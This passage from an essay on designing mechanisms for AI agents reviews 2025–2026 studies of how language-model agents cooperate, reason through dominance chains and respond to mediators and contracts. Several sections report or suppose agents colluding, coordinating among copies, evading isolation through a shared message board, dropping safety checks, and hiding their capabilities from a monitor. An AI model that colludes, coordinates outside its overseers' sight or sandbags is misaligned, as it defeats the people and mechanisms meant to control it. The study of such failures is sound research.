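A designer may welcome some of the ways agents depart from their payoffs. A principal who wants a team to work could pay an agent like Fable less than the team bonus formula requires, but she could not rely on its generosity in every setting. When Malenfant's agents played the whole game with an unscripted partner, Fable checked in 55.6 per cent of cases when checking was free and in only 5.6 per cent when the fee was 0.15. Sol still checked in 70 per cent of cases at a fee of 0.30, where checking stops being worthwhile for the pair.

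How AI agents play also depends on how the game is worded. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios, such as two defence ministers deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Many were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. On average, both players cooperated in 47 per cent of these, but in 98 per cent with Claude 4.5 Opus and 2 per cent with Grok 4.1 Fast. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models played the equilibrium about 91 per cent of the time.

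Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, told six models to maximise their own points, and all but the oldest defected almost every time. So a designer can make many models follow payoffs by stating the payoffs as numbers and telling the models to maximise them. But she may then lose cooperation that she was getting without incentives.

Strategy-proof mechanisms should be the easiest for agents to handle. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents in matching markets came closer to the designer's intended result under strategy-proof rules. But in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), one model almost always behaved as a strategy-proof auction requires, while another hardly ever did in the same auction. Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that there is too little evidence about AI agents' preferences and beliefs. They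 note that language models may resemble textbook economic agents partly because the models were trained on those textbooks.

### How many steps can they follow?

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, designed games in which each extra step of reasoning leads to a different action. In one, each player names a number from 50 to 70 and receives that many points, plus a bonus of 24 for naming exactly 2 less than the opponent. A player who ignores the opponent names 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and ten steps of reasoning lead to 50.

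Four models played against opponents of known reasoning depth. In one condition, the instructions described that depth. In the other, the model saw 30 of the opponent's past moves and had to work out the depth itself. The table shows how often the models chose exactly the right action, with the range across models.

| Game | Opponent's depth described | Depth inferred from past moves |
|---|---|---|
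| Number game above | 49.0–91.0 per cent | 80.5–90.5 per cent |
| Five-player ring version | 41.1–86.7 per cent | 55.0–65.6 per cent |
| All-pay auction | 54.0–92.5 per cent | 10.0–18.0 per cent |
| Dividing a sum by simultaneous demands | 49.0–88.0 per cent | 0.5–2.5 per cent |

The lowest figures in the middle column all belong to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to stop one step short. It was within one step of the right answer at least 91 per cent of the time. Zhang and Sarkar examined its reasoning and found that it usually calculated each best reply correctly but took the wrong number of steps. The other three models did well at most depths, although Gemma 4 31B began to fail at nine and ten steps, compared with the two or three that most people manage.

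How much a missing step matters depends on the mechanism. In the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism, an agent that stops one step too early gets one report out of 101 wrong. In the three-message game, an agent that stops one step too early might send C instead of the truth.

The right-hand column is more worrying for a designer. Iterated dominance requires agents to follow the whole chain, and they can do that without studying past moves if they are sure the others will do the same. Otherwise, they have to judge how far the others will go. The models' poor results in two of the games suggest that they could misjudge this badly even with a record of past play.

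Success in a famous game may also be weak evidence of success in a new one. Tewolde and colleagues included a Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each choose a price from $2 to $5 and gain by slightly undercutting each other. Reaching $2 takes three rounds of elimination. The recent models usually chose it, but they may have memorized the answer. Zhang and Sarkar cite a study in which models did much worse when random payoff tables replaced well-known games, and a designer's new mechanism will be more like the random tables.

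Some models do not adjust at all while they play. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models, an older family, play a ten-round game in which players contribute to a common fund. People usually contribute less as the rounds go by, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose, with no drop even in the last round. Teo cites a broader comparison in which 25 models did defect in the last round.

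### Do added incentives help?

Cobben and colleagues also tested five changes to their scenarios. They added a description of each change to the text and gave the revised text to six models. Before the changes, the models chose what was best for the two players together 62 per cent of the time and played an equilibrium 44 per cent of the time.

| Arrangement | Change in choices that are best for the pair | Change in equilibrium play |
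|---|---|---|
| Players exchange non-binding messages | between +3 and +31 points | +8 points |
| A binding agreement fixes some of the actions | +3 points | +10 points |
| Players pay each other depending on their actions | between +3 and +31 points | −5 points |
| An agreement carries penalties for breaking it | between +3 and +31 points | −2 points |
| A trusted mediator privately advises each player | +31 points | −2 points |

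Some serious failures don't show up in the averages. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would like to go straight while the other swerves. Crashes rose from 6 to 38 per cent with binding agreements and to 26 per cent with messages. Chicken has two equilibria in which only one driver swerves. The arrangement led each model to expect the one it preferred, in which the other driver swerves, so the models often went straight.

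The models did poorly in games with a safe but inferior equilibrium, even when the players had no conflict of interest. In a Stag Hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. The models cooperated only 57 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-5.2 only 31 per cent. They did better when they only had to choose the same option as each other, succeeding in 85 per cent of cases when payoffs were shown. This was partly because they tended to pick the first option listed, and their success rate fell by 10.5 percentage points when Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order. A designer who hopes that agents will settle on a good equilibrium because it is focal may be relying on the order in which her instructions list the options.

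Tewolde and colleagues let the models play under working mechanisms instead of only describing the mechanisms. Without any mechanism, the models achieved 7 per cent of the gain from full cooperation. Reputation systems raised this to between 23 and 32 per cent, repeated play with the same partner to 59, mediators to 70 and contracts to 80. The contracts here were payments between players that changed what each action was worth. Cobben and colleagues used the word for something else, which is probably why contracts did so much worse in their study.

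All these mechanisms offer only partial implementation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under contracts, mediators, repeated play and the more detailed of their two reputation systems, but note that universal defection remains one too. In their simulations, universal defection did not take over. When users kept switching to the models that earned the most, cooperation rose to between 90 and 100 per cent with contracts, mediators or repeated play. But the simulations started with six models that already cooperated much of the time, so they do not show how a group that began by defecting would come to cooperate.

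With a mediator, a designer could remove the bad equilibrium almost for free. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects while the other cooperates earns 3, and the other earns 0. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate their decision, and defects for a player who delegates alone:

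| Own choice | Other delegates | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, but if both players defect, neither gains by delegating alone. The designer can break this tie by promising 0.1 to any player who delegates when the other does not. The first row becomes 2, 3.1 and 1.1, so delegating strictly dominates both alternatives. Both players delegate, and the designer never has to pay. This takes only one round of eliminating dominated strategies, so the agents don't have to predict each other.

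A promise of 0.1 might be too small to influence some models, and the designer could raise it. But if the promise exceeded 1, two players who shared their earnings would do better by having one delegate while the other cooperated. Together they would earn more than 4, at the designer's expense.

### Do they decide separately?

A Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by one agent at a time. That may be too little protection against AI agents, which might deviate together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that were meant to be isolated shared a message board in July 2026, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group.

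Agents can easily defeat the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism if they can make agreements with each other. In the earlier example, Alice and Carol want oil and the authority wants nuclear power. If both lie in all 101 reports, they outvote Bob, and each pays a fine of 1 for an outcome worth up to 100. They could avoid this fine if Alice also lied about herself, though she would lose 1.2 on average by doing so. Larger fines for contradictions would not help, because their reports would agree.

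Copies of the same model may coordinate without communicating. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes experiments in which models learned how similar the other player was to them. Some treated the similarity as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. With the payoffs above, if this probability is p, cooperating earns 2p on average and defecting earns p + 3(1 − p). Cooperating therefore earns more when p is above three quarters, even though defecting is dominant. Other models treated the other player as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100 per cent similarity.

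This kind of reasoning can also make a mechanism fail. In the three-message game, two copies that expect to send the same message would each expect a payoff of 0 if both tell the truth, 0 if both lie and −1/2 if both send C. They would therefore have no reason to switch from lying to either of the other messages.

AI agents may also have strategies that the designer never listed. Hadfield and Koh discuss agents that can read each other's source code. An agent could then commit to cooperating only with agents that run the same program. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this can make cooperation an equilibrium of a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. That extra equilibrium is good, but two bidders could use the same method to keep the price low.

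A designer may not know how many agents she faces. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) points out that mechanism design usually treats each identity as a separate agent, although new identities cost almost nothing on many digital systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them.

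False identities would break Maskin's canonical mechanism, because someone who controlled two of three identities could make the honest agent look like the lone dissenter. Ignoring duplicate reports does not solve the problem. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) explains that two independent witnesses may report the same thing, while one party may reword a single observation to make it look like several.

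Cutting off communication would make collusion harder, but it may also make behaviour less stable. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), four small models played simple games repeatedly. They changed their action between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time when they could exchange one sentence before playing.

Once collusion has begun, changing the incentives may not end it. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had learned to collude for a reward kept colluding after the reward stopped, even when they knew it had stopped. Replacing one partner did not end the collusion, because the remaining agent continued it, but erasing the agents' memory did. A designer who removes a bad equilibrium while agents are already playing it might therefore also have to reset the agents.

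### What designers promise so far

Most recent theory about mechanisms for AI agents does not try to remove bad equilibria. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists implementation theory and mechanisms for AI as separate lines of research. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies AI agents that may have unknown aims and may pretend to be less capable than they are, but cannot pass tests beyond their ability. It proves a revelation principle for this setting, so a designer need only consider mechanisms in which honesty and obedience are an equilibrium. It leaves robust full implementation for future work. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the approach to agents whose aims and abilities change over time, and also uses a revelation principle.

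In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, if agents hold sufficiently different beliefs about one another, the designer can get any outcome she wants by scoring each agent's report against the others' reports. This is similar to peer prediction, where Gao and colleagues' players settled on a shared lie far more often than on the truth. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether current AI agents have the elaborate beliefs about one another that the theory allows for.

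Another example from Bergemann and colleagues does produce a unique choice at each step. A weak monitor chooses how to reward a stronger agent. The monitor knows how the agent's aims differ from the designer's but not the state of the world, and it may itself be biased. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu of reward schemes for which the monitor has a single best choice, whatever its bias. The agent then has a single best action, the one the designer wants. The monitor has to predict the agent's choice, but neither has to reason further about the other.

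Their paper also identifies an advantage that designers of AI systems have over employers and governments. Raising an AI agent's reward need not cost money, and the reward has no natural size limit. Large rewards and penalties could therefore replace the long chains of reasoning that small fines require. This works only if the agent pursues the reward, and Malenfant's results suggest that agents don't always do so.

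### Norms, training or a unique equilibrium?

Telling agents how to behave, without enforcement, did little to prevent severe collusion in *Institutional AI* (2026), which simulated markets where models decided how much to produce. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without any rules, 44.4 per cent when the agents had a written constitution, and 5.6 per cent under an enforced system of rules and sanctions.

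Training can work better than written norms. Fable was willing to check its partner's work at its own expense without a bonus, presumably because of its training. But a market designer does not train the agents that use her market, and the agents' owners may prefer agents that put their owners first. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the highest-earning models with no mechanism in place, the more cooperative models disappeared. Training is therefore most promising when one organisation controls all the agents and wants them to help one another.

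The designer could also wait for the agents to learn. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) shows that agents that learn from one another's past play, and choose actions by sampling from their beliefs, eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided their initial beliefs do not rule out what the others do. The result does not determine which equilibrium they will reach, and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has many. Agents that look only one round ahead come close to an equilibrium of the single round, so a design that makes this equilibrium unique could work for them. Nisan and Zerah's theorem about learners that avoid dominated actions, and Banerjee and colleagues' mechanism for regret-matching agents, also suit such short-sighted learners. Agents that plan further ahead may sustain other outcomes.

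Learners may also reach the right outcome in a way that later fails. Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the instructions given to Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model. Its team's success rate rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but the share of cases in which it checked its partner's work fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The unsafe option had always looked the most attractive, and the improved instructions relied on this pattern. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent in one version and to zero in another. Agents trained with Malenfant's alternative method, which rewards an agent for the difference its checking makes, kept checking when the pattern changed.

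For agents that belong to different owners, the evidence favours a trusted mediator or enforceable payments over appeals to good behaviour. Adding a one-step dominance argument can cost very little, as the promise of 0.1 shows, and it helps most where agents might otherwise expect one another to defect. Longer chains of dominance arguments are harder to justify because they require every agent to rely on the reasoning of models it may not be able to identify, and because two copies of the same model can defeat them by acting together. Even the one-step design needs a way to verify that the two players are separate.
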